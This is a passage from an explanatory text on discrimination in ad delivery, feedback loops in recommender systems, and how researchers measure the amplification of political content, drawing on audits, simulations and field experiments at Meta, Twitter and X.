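The researchers had asked the platforms to show these ads to people likely to act on them, so Facebook could have said it was only doing what the advertiser wanted. When the researchers reran the Facebook ads with the goal of reaching as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three tests for each kind of job still showed a significant skew.

This answers the defence about qualifications well, at least for three kinds of job in early 2021. It answers the objection about interest less completely. Women might really be more interested in driving for Instacart than for Domino's, and we can't tell from the ads how much of that interest comes from seeing who already works there. Imana and colleagues argue that such differences may not be a legal excuse, even if acting on them earns more clicks, because they have nothing to do with ability to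 do the job. A real difference in average interest can also keep an ad from most of the interested people in one group, as in the invented example.

### Remedies and rulings since

The first remedies limited what advertisers could ask for. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop letting them target housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code. A later audit led by Piotr Sapiezynski, one of Ali's co-authors, found that demographic bias persisted in Lookalike Audiences and another tool, Special Ad Audiences (described in Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*).

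In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice settled a housing case with Meta. Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. It also paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department, a later agreement on targets for the system put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

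The new system corrects the result of the predictions and leaves the predictions themselves alone. Whenever Meta has a place for an ad, it holds an auction in which each ad's value is:

total value = bid × predicted chance of the desired action + quality score

For an ad that the advertiser has declared as housing, Meta repeatedly compares the people who have seen it with the people eligible to see it. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the eligible showings and its share of the actual ones. If men make up 50% of the eligible showings and 40% of the actual ones, and women make up the rest, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. The system then raises or lowers the bid for particular users to bring the variance closer to its target. One target is a variance by race of no more than 10% for 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 showings.

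The part of the system that adjusts the bids receives an embedding of the user and the latest variance, but not the user's race or sex. Imana and colleagues ran an ad for a hair product with and without declaring it as a housing ad. The audience was 60–65% Black without the declaration and 43–44% Black with it. The correction could hardly have changed the audience that much unless the embedding carried a lot of information about race. This is probably the clearest real example of a model acting on a trait that isn't among its inputs, in this case to reduce a skew.

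In 36 paired tests in their 2025 audit, the researchers found that the system generally reduced variance. For race, variance fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests. The researchers had to estimate Meta's target by averaging the corrected ads, so those ads may look closer to the target than they were. The change in the hair ad's audience doesn't depend on that estimate.

With the correction, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests with the hair ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. The settlement counts how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would get a perfect score for balance between the sexes.

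Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which no court had set a target. When the researchers declared the hair ad to be one of these, its audience was still 55–60% Black. This result comes from one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the system corrects much less for the kinds of ads criticised in the earlier experiments.

European bodies have since ruled directly on job ads. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* reported in October 2026 that Global Witness had paid to run ads for real vacancies on Facebook in 2022 and 2023, using gender-neutral pictures and wording. According to MediaLaws, men were 90.9% of the people who saw ads for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women were 78.6% of those who saw ads for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher.

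These jobs call for different skills, so the test, unlike Imana's pairs, did not rule out qualifications as an explanation. Dutch law did not require it to. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that the figures created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, which Meta had failed to rebut. According to a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute also found that Meta had a duty to check its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found.

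France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Meta rejected the ruling the following month (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It faced no immediate penalty because the watchdog's decisions are not binding. If a company ignores its recommendations, the watchdog can order the company to act by a deadline and then publish a special report naming it (Défenseur des droits, *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025*, 2026).

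### Recommending extremist groups

Outside advertising, matching people by similarity can bring together those who share a harmful interest. In 2016 Monica Lee, a researcher at Facebook, found that the company was promoting extremist groups as well as hosting them. In an internal presentation quoted by Hao, Lee reported that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

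A model that predicts which groups people will join can recommend extremist groups without any label for extremism. If members of one extremist group often join another, the model learns to treat the two as similar, as it would two sourdough baking groups with overlapping members. The model then recommends the second group to members of the first, and to people whose behaviour resembles theirs.

The 64% figure counts people by how they joined. Some of them would have found the groups anyway through friends or a search, and the figure doesn't show how many. It also doesn't show which correlations the models used.

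Facebook's response was slow. In 2017 its chief product officer, Chris Cox, set up a task force on whether maximising engagement contributed to political polarisation. It found that the two were correlated and that reducing polarisation would lower engagement. In mid-2018 the task force proposed several fixes, including changes to the recommendation algorithms. Hao reports that Facebook's leaders repeatedly weakened or stopped efforts to clean up misinformation because those efforts would have reduced growth.

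A hand-written ban on recommending known extremist groups would be simpler but would cover only the groups on its list. If members of a banned group start another under a harmless name, the model may well place the new group close to the old one and recommend it to the same people until someone adds it to the list.

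## Feedback loops: how training on past engagement amplifies patterns

The job-ad example stopped after one round. All 1,000 people who saw the ad followed the page, and 800 of them were in Group A. If the platform retrains on their clicks, the next model will have much more data about how followers react to the ad but no new data about anyone else.

Training a recommender on past engagement creates a feedback loop. A model scores items, and the scores determine what each user sees. Users can respond only to what they see. The platform adds their responses to its training data and trains the next model, whose scores determine what users see in the following round.

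The loop distorts the data in at least two ways, both defined in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026). Exposure bias arises because users can't click on items they never saw, so a missing click may mean that the user wasn't interested, or only that the item never appeared. Position bias arises because items near the top of a list get more attention, however well they suit the user. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) uses a common approximation in which attention is proportional to rank to the power of −0.8. By that formula, an item in tenth place gets about 16% of the attention it would get in first place. A model trained on raw clicks will treat much of this difference as a difference in quality.

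### Two equally good videos

Suppose two equally good videos each have a true click rate of 10%. The platform shows each 100 times, and the first gets 12 clicks while the second gets 8. Chance alone produces a gap of at least four clicks about 40% of the time.

A ranker that always shows the video with the highest estimated click rate will now show only the first video. The second video's estimate will stay at 8%, even after a million more showings of the first, because the ranker gets no new data about the second. About one time in eight, the first video does badly enough that its own estimate falls below 8%. The ranker then switches to the second video, and usually the first video's estimate is the one that stops changing.

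Now suppose the platform gives the second video 10% of the next 1,000 showings. This is called exploration, which means showing items that the model doesn't currently rank highest in order to get data about them. If clicks follow the true rate, the estimates become:

| | After 100 showings each | 1,000 more, always showing the leader | 1,000 more, with 10% for the second video |
|---|---|---|---|
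| First video | 12/100 = 12% | 112/1,100 = 10.2% | 102/1,000 = 10.2% |
| Second video | 8/100 = 8% | 8/100 = 8% | 18/200 = 9.0% |

The correction is slow because the unlucky first 100 showings stay in the average and only one new showing in ten goes to the second video. On average, the second video's estimate comes within half a percentage point of its true value after 3,000 further showings of the pair, and within a tenth of a point after 19,000. Until the order changes, the first video keeps 90% of the exposure, although it is no better. In about a quarter of cases, the second video would already be ahead by chance after the first 1,000 showings.

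Exploration loses no clicks in this example because the videos are equally good, but the platform's operators don't know that. If the second video's true click rate were 8%, its 100 showings would produce 8 clicks instead of the 10 the first video would have produced. A platform that explores millions of new videos, most of which don't interest most people, loses clicks now to get better estimates later.

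### Reproducing a pattern and amplifying it

A feedback loop can preserve a pattern without amplifying it. Suppose the platform shows each video in proportion to the clicks it has received so far, which gives the first video 60% of showings and the second 40%. Because the true click rates are equal, the next 100 clicks will, on average, repeat this accidental 60-40 split, and so will every 100 after that.

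The ranker that always shows the leading video amplifies the same 60:40 split in clicks into a 100:0 split in exposure. The two platforms have the same data and videos, and differ only in how strongly the ranking favours whatever is slightly ahead. The cutoff in the job-ad example widened a gap in the same way.

Amplification is sometimes good. If the first video were better, showing it more often would be right. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) makes this point about popular items generally, and adds that it is hard to tell whether an item became popular because of its quality or because the system recommended it. The click counts look the same in both cases.

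### Loops through data, tastes and creators

In the two-video example, the loop works entirely through the data, while people's tastes and the videos stay the same. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by what a decision changes. Pagan and colleagues checked their five types against 24 earlier papers. Baumann's 2025 thesis reprints the classification.

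| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person | Recommended articles shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | What the model records about the person | Recorded viewing time depends on what the system suggested |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayments only from people who got loans |
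| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes a borrower likelier to default |

The two videos are an example of the ML model loop. By these definitions, position bias belongs to an outcome loop, because putting an item at the top makes a click more likely, and the model then trains on that click.

Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend. In the sampling version, users who didn't get the recommendation left, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The group that was initially less interested in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In the individual version, recommendations changed users' interest in the item, and the two groups moved towards opposite extremes.

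The feature loop had the opposite effect. The model at first underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error disappeared as recommendations produced accurate new observations. Loops can therefore remove a bias as well as strengthen one, depending on what information they return to the model.

Creators also adapt to the ranking. When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, uploaders responded with sensational thumbnails, so the next model trained on a different set of videos. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people change their behaviour to get a better decision from the system. Creators can also give up, which removes their work from everyone's future recommendations.

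### Two early results

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied the loop through tastes. They represent a user's interest in an item by a number, and call the process degenerate if that number can move arbitrarily far from where it started. In the simplest version, each showing changes the interest like this:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

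Suppose b is 0. If k is 0.01, then after 100 showings the interest is 2.7 times what it was, and it keeps growing. If k is −0.01, it has fallen to 37% of its starting value and is fading towards zero. In general, interest settles when k is between −2 and 0 and runs away when k is positive. The paper's theorems extend this to changes with a random part. Interest runs away for good if each showing, on average, raises it by more than some fixed amount once it is high enough and lowers it by more than some fixed amount once it is low enough.

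The proofs assume a single user and items that don't affect one another. More importantly, they show what would happen if tastes reinforced themselves in this way, but not whether real tastes do. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly, so testing the theory would require a good proxy for it.

They also simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a stock of 100. A click raised the user's interest in most of the items that mattered, and not clicking on a recommended item lowered it. Under four of the five ranking methods, recommendations and interests soon narrowed to the same five items. Random choice was the exception, though it still changed the user's interests slowly. More accurate prediction sped up the narrowing. Adding a little noise to an accurate model sped it up further by helping to uncover the items whose appeal grew fastest, but a lot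 of noise slowed it down.

The most reliable protection was a growing stock of items. With a fixed stock and endless recommendations, the system must show at least one item an unlimited number of times, and a user's interest in that item may keep moving toward an extreme. If new items arrive fast enough, the platform can cap how often anyone sees each one.

Chaney and colleagues found a different kind of narrowing in a simulation of 100 users whose preferences stayed fixed. In each round, every user picked one new item based on both how much they expected to like it and how high it ranked on their list. The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure how similar users' picks became. The index is the number of items two users have both picked divided by the number that either has picked. Two users with ten picks each and five in common score 5/15, or 0.33.

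People with the same taste should end up with some of the same items, so the baseline was an ideal system that knew exactly what everyone liked. When the simulated platform trained its model once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained every round on all previous data, every method except random choice made users more similar than the ideal system did, and the excess kept growing. Users didn't get better items in return, and those who got the least value from their choices also tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

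Comparing training once with training repeatedly separates the effect of the loop from the effect of having a recommender at all. The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. One assumption is that these users already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value before choosing it. That left a recommender little to add, which may help explain why the extra similarity brought them no benefit.

### The diversity paradox

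Since at least 2009, some studies have found that recommenders make each person's choices more varied while making everyone's choices, taken together, less varied. This apparent contradiction is called the "diversity paradox", but both findings can be true. Suppose ten shoppers each buy a different favourite product nine times and coffee once. Coffee accounts for 10 of the 100 purchases, and each favourite accounts for 9. A recommender then leads each shopper to buy coffee five times and the favourite five times. Each shopper's purchases are now more evenly split, but coffee accounts for half of all sales.

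*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern by simulating shoppers using real Amazon purchase histories. Four months later, the team revised its interpretation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), which argues that individual variety appears to rise when different platforms are compared at one moment, but falls on a single platform over time.

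The new simulation used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. It tested eight recommenders, each retrained monthly for two simulated years. The researchers varied the adoption rate from 0 to 100%. This rate is the chance that a user picks from the 20 recommended items instead of choosing independently. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets an equal share and close to 1 when one item gets nearly everything.

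At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more balanced choices, though the difference was clear on Last.fm and only slight on Amazon. Heavier use of recommendations gave users a more varied starting point, but at any given adoption rate, individual users' choices became less balanced month after month.

This decline is harder to attribute to the recommender, because it happened at every adoption rate, including zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation. Part of it must come from how the simulated users choose for themselves. They draw 40% of their independent options from things they have often bought before and another 40% from bestsellers, so some narrowing is built into the simulation. The measure is also limited because it covers only the items a person has chosen, so someone who buys two products equally often scores the same as someone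 who buys twenty equally often.

The evidence about collective variety is stronger, because that outcome changed with the adoption rate. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average similarity between customers. On Last.fm, similarity rose by at most 15%, and one simple method that recommends items resembling a user's past choices slightly reduced it. Concentration thus depends heavily on the recommender and the catalogue, so a result for shopping may not hold for music.

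### Users and creators as one system

De Pasquale and colleagues model the recommender, its users and content creators as one system using control theory, the mathematics used for thermostats and autopilots. A thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heating to reach a target. A recommender also measures and adjusts, but usually to increase engagement, with no target for what happens to opinions or creators over the following months.

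Their example of opinions uses a scale from 0 to 1. After each recommendation, the user's opinion moves a little towards it:

next opinion = (1 − α) × current opinion + α × recommendation

The platform recommends content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 are at 0.83 and 0.17 after ten rounds, and they keep moving towards opposite ends of the scale.

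One remedy is to replace some recommendations with random ones. If a fifth of them are random, a user who stays above 0.5 receives recommendations that average 0.9, so that user's opinion settles around 0.9 instead of 1, and the other user's settles around 0.1. The random recommendations keep both users away from the extremes, but at this share the two remain far apart. They also reduce engagement, because people in the model engage most with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that real people also engage with posts that enrage them.

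In one example, a platform recommends one creator to each user, and the users fall into three groups of 100, 100 and 10. Creator 1 is worth 0.9 to everyone in the two large groups. Creator 2 is worth 0.9 to the small group, 0.4 to the second large group and 0.1 to the first. Creator 3 is worth almost nothing to anybody. If each user gets the best match, the total value is 189, but Creator 2 reaches only 10 of the 210 users, or 4.8%. Creators in this model tend to leave when their share falls below 10%. If Creator 2 leaves, the small group gets Creator 1, which is worth only 0.2 to them, and the total falls to 182.

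An exposure limit prevents this by guaranteeing each creator, or each kind of content, a minimum share:

exposure of a group = average, over users, of the visibility of every position that the group's items occupy ≥ ε

To raise Creator 2 to 13%, the platform has to recommend that creator to about 17 people in the second large group, who prefer Creator 1. The total value is then about 180, slightly less than the 182 the platform would get by letting Creator 2 leave, but the ten people in the small group keep the creator they like. In this example, the limit mostly moves value from a large group to a small one, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the small group matters.

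A uniform minimum would also force the platform to promote Creator 3. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore consider a second version, which guarantees each creator exposure in proportion to how much users would value their work. With the figures above, Creator 2 would be guaranteed 59 times as many showings as Creator 3. But the platform has to estimate that value using data from the same feedback loop.

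The platform can meet the minimum over time rather than in every list. It can track how far each group has fallen behind its target and boost that group in proportion to the shortfall, so that the group catches up when suitable users are online. Meta's correction for housing ads also measures a gap repeatedly and adjusts the bids to close it.

### Exploration and weighting on real platforms

The benefit of exploration is difficult to measure. An ordinary A/B test gives two groups of users different rankings of the same pool of videos. If exploration in one group uncovers a good video, the other group soon sees it too, so comparing the groups reveals the drawbacks of exploring but misses this benefit.

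In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues avoided this on a short-video platform with billions of users by dividing the videos as well as the users. Each group of users saw only its own share of the videos. One group got the usual ranking, while the other had some places reserved for new or little-watched videos. A video was no longer eligible for these places once it had passed a set number of positive reactions, and the researchers measured only how it performed afterwards.

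Over three months, about 50% more videos in the exploration group reached 10,000 later positive reactions, and the increase was similar at one million and ten million. The usual ranking had evidently failed to surface videos that could become very popular. Some of the gain came from a feedback loop that benefited creators, who made more successful videos in the group with exploration.

Weighting is another remedy, and it works on the data the platform already has. Each recorded response counts in inverse proportion to the chance that the item had of appearing, a method called inverse-propensity weighting:

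estimated click rate = (1 / number of requests) × sum of (each click ÷ the chance of showing that item)

In the two-video example, the platform handled 1,000 requests after the first 200 showings. The first video had a 90% chance of being shown each time and received 90 clicks, while the second had a 10% chance and received 10. Judged by raw clicks, the first seems nine times as popular. Dividing each video's clicks by its chance of being shown gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100, so both have an estimated click rate of 10%. The same weighting can correct for position. If attention follows the −0.8 rule, a click in tenth place should count about 6.3 times as much as one in first place.

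The method needs some exploration, because an item that had no chance of appearing has no clicks to weight and the formula would divide by zero. It is also noisy for rarely shown items. One extra lucky click raises the second video's estimate by a full percentage point but the first video's by only about a tenth of a point. The platform also has to record each item's chance of appearing at the time, which is why Chaney and colleagues urge companies to log details of the system in use along with users' behaviour. In a preliminary test in their simulation, weighting made users less alike and gave them better items.

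Researchers have tested few remedies with the feedback loop running. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy either over repeated retraining or on live users. Fourteen of the 24 relied on simulation alone, and just over half measured only performance, such as click rates, and not fairness. A remedy that performs well on a fixed dataset can stop working after several rounds of retraining, so the many papers that don't test for this provide little evidence about long-term effects.

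### How much depends on the simulated users

The main objection to research on feedback loops is that most of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers decide how users behave. For example, simulated users develop extreme tastes when researchers assume that each click strengthens a preference, and they polarise when researchers assume that opinions move towards whatever the platform recommends. These results follow from the assumptions, but much of the dispute is about whether real users behave that way.

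Changing the user model can reverse the result. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) considers people who notice their opinions drifting and respond. Their opinions drifted furthest when they kept consuming at a constant rate, and returned to where they had started when they cut back over time. Real users presumably include both kinds, in proportions that can't be determined from a simulation.

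The objection is weaker for loops through data. The second video gets stuck at 8% whatever one believes about human psychology, because a system that never shows an item can't get new clicks on it. It is still unclear how often this happens on platforms that already explore, and how much it matters there.

*PIE* (2023) describes a live A/B test in which some users saw exploratory videos. The number of strong connections between viewers and creators rose by 0.55% when the platform didn't train its model on these users' responses, and by 3.50% when it did. This suggests that most of the benefit depended on training the model on the responses.

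The most direct field evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which studied a campaign to get users of a large short-video platform to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, compared with users outside the campaign. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

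Luo and colleagues' explanation resembles the two-video example. In their account, the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect that those users liked them. The campaign forced it to try showing them more, the users responded, and the updated system kept showing them more celebrity content after the reminders ended.

Because the platform chose the users at random, the campaign almost certainly caused the increase. The role of retraining is an inference, since a week of late nights might have formed a habit that lasted without any change in the recommendations. But the mix of videos in the feeds also changed, and the effects differed according to how much of this content users had seen before, which fits the researchers' explanation better than habit alone. The experiment also shows how a loop can work against its operator's intentions. The platform wanted people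 to watch less at night, but it collected data on which videos they watched.

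## Measuring what the ranking itself causes

The effect of the bedtime campaign was fairly clear because the platform could compare users who got extra celebrity videos with users who didn't. Most complaints about ranking have no such comparison behind them. If someone's feed is full of angry political posts, the ranking may be the cause, but the user may also follow angry people, or political posts may have been angrier than usual that week.

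Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking gives to some content, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is another ranking that the platform could have used:

amplification = (exposure under the actual ranking ÷ exposure under the baseline) − 1

A figure of 0% means both rankings show the content equally often, and 100% means the actual ranking shows it twice as often. A negative figure means the actual ranking shows it less often.

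### One feed, four baselines

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first 100 posts in a user's ranked feed include 24 about politics. The amplification of politics depends on what the other rankings would have shown:

| Baseline | Political posts in the first 100 | Amplification by the actual feed |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 30 | −20% |
| Random order | 20 | +20% |
| Most popular first | 40 | −40% |
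| Same feed without the reply prediction | 16 | +50% |

All four figures are correct, so the platform can truthfully say that it shows less politics than a newest-first feed would, and a critic can also be right that predicting replies increases the amount of politics shown by half.

Newest first is a natural baseline where users can choose it, but it favours accounts that post often. Comparing the ranking with random order shows whether it places political posts higher than others in the same pool, though the result changes if the pool also includes strangers' posts. Popularity depends partly on earlier rankings, so a most-popular baseline already contains some of the effect being measured. Removing one component of the ranking is the closest to a decision an engineer could make, but it measures only that component's effect.

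*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, summarises experiments on Facebook in which content from untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the average feed. Showing the newest posts first raised the amount by 68.8%, while removing reshared posts cut it by 30.6%. The ordinary feed therefore showed about 41% less of this content than the newest-first feed and 44% more than the feed without reshared posts.

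### Exposure, influence and harm

People who say that an algorithm "amplifies extremism" often merge three claims: that the ranking shows more of it, that this changes people, and that the change is harmful. Comparing two feeds is enough to test the first claim. Testing the second requires giving similar people different feeds, preferably assigned at random, and measuring the people later. Testing the third also requires a standard for what is bad for users or other people.

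A feed can show someone more football without making them more interested in it. It can also get them interested in cooking, an influence hardly anyone would call a harm.

### Twitter's control group

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a newest-first timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. Across seven countries, it counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given party's legislators between April and August 2020.

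All the major parties reached more people on the ranked timeline. In every one of the seven countries except Germany, the largest mainstream party of the right gained significantly more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada the gains were 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom they were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Contrary to a common belief about ranking, far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

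A ranked timeline probably increases the reach of many accounts, because it keeps people on the site for longer and adds tweets from accounts they don't follow. So the gap between parties is more interesting than the general rise in reach.

The gap disappeared when the researchers measured each politician separately. They found no significant link between a politician's party and how much the ranking amplified that politician's tweets. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200:

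| | Party's audience, newest first | Party's audience, ranked | Party's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 200 (no overlap) | 300 (100 people see both) | 50% |
| Party B | 100 (the same people see both) | 300 (100 people see both) | 200% |

Party B gains four times as much as Party A, although the ranking treated all four politicians alike. The party figure is suitable for measuring how many voters a party reaches, but it doesn't show that the ranking favours politicians for being on the right.

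The results also depend on how the sources are labeled. The researchers repeated the exercise with links to American news outlets, using two sets of ratings for political bias. With one set, the ranking amplified the partisan right only marginally more than the partisan left. With the other, the partisan left was amplified clearly less than most other groups.

The ranking also affected the control group indirectly, because its members saw tweets that people with ranked timelines had shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to have made the two groups look more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect.

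### Comparing the feed with what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked at what the tweets contained and how readers felt about them. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets from the user's ranked timeline and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet.

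The differences are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17 SD). Readers valued the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but valued the political ones less (0.18 SD). The ranking therefore seems to have promoted political tweets that people responded to but would rather not have seen.

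The researchers also built a third timeline by sorting the same 20 or so tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The experiment may underestimate what a platform could do with a full stock of posts, because it drew on only these tweets, half of which were picked for engagement.

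Another audit of the same platform, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), found that the ranked timeline contained less news than the chronological one, but its news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. This is compatible with Milli's result, since a ranking can show angrier tweets in general and still show news from better sources.

### Switching the ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

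The readers in Milli's study reacted to single tweets, and such reactions may fade within minutes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested for lasting effects, with Meta's cooperation, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, they randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a newest-first feed or the usual ranking.

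On Facebook, showing the newest posts first raised political content by 15.2% and cut posts with uncivil content by 43%. Participants with the newest-first feed spent 37% more time on the platforms than the average US user, compared with 73% more for those with the ranked feed. But the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Related experiments had similar results. Removing reshares did not detectably change polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a study of 23,377 Facebook users, found the same for reducing posts from politically like-minded sources. A later paper from the same project tested removing sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70% and none of ten outcomes changed on either platform, according to UTS's *Meta-backed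 research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). However, a typical Facebook user lost only about three of 250 posts a day.

Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the first results added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation, Kelly reports in *Chronological feeds won't fix platform polarization, new Meta-backed research suggests*. The project's lead academics, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, were more cautious. They said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change political attitudes, and added, "What we don't know is why." Three months may have been too short, or the participants may have got similar political content from television.

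Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) disputed the experiment's baseline in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, partly to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. The changes altered the ordinary feed in the middle of the experiment, and the paper reporting the experiment did not mention them. Using other Facebook data, Bagchi's team estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%.

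A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If untrustworthy content made up 2.6% of the ranked feed, it made up about 4.4% of the newest-first feed. Without a 24% cut, the ranked feed's share would have been about 3.4%, which is 22% lower than the newest-first share instead of 41% lower. This estimate treats two different measures of untrustworthy content as the same and assumes that the changes applied throughout, which they did not. The original finding about exposure therefore probably still holds, but in a weaker form.

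The null results on attitudes also still hold, but they come from comparing a newest-first feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook. Outsiders can't tell exactly how cautious it was, because the leaked memo discussed in Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* describes only 12 of the 63 changes.

### Switching the ranking on and off at X

The Meta experiments took people off a ranking they already used. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching people both onto and off a ranked feed. The study didn't need X's cooperation, because in 2023 users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a newest-first feed, "Following".

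The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people in the final sample, 3,759 (76%) had started on the ranked feed and 1,206 (24%) on the newest-first feed. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

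| Outcome | Stayed on newest first | Moved onto ranked feed | Stayed on ranked feed | Moved off ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-aligned priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

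Moving onto the ranked feed raised support for Republican-aligned priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised the share of people who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2). Both estimates are very uncertain. An index of all the questions on policy and current events is better evidence, because it prevents anyone from selecting only the answers that happened to move. The index shifted in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21).

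Moving off the ranked feed had no comparable effect. That comparison had three times as many participants, so a small sample does not explain the result. The published estimates are precise enough to make an equal and opposite effect very unlikely.

Neither move detectably changed partisanship or affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The opinions that shifted were about policies and events in the news. Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the shift and Democrats hardly moved, but the sample is too small to compare the groups firmly.

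Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, so the researchers could measure exposure separately from influence. A post in the ranked feed was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be conservative (a relative increase of about 20%) and 1.0 point more likely to be liberal (about 3%). Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

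### Why switching off may change nothing

The researchers' explanation for the asymmetry is that people follow some of the new accounts the ranked feed shows them, and still follow those accounts after switching back to a chronological feed. If so, the chronological feed would still reflect the earlier ranking and could not serve as an untouched baseline.

Several results support this. People who moved onto the ranked feed became 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who stayed on newest first, while moving off it made no significant difference to whom people followed. The researchers also recorded what participants' newest-first feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. Posts by conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common in the feeds of people who had moved onto ranking, a relative increase of 60%, and no such difference existed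 beforehand. This is good evidence that a few weeks of ranking can change the newest-first baseline itself, although it comes from the minority of participants who ran the extension.

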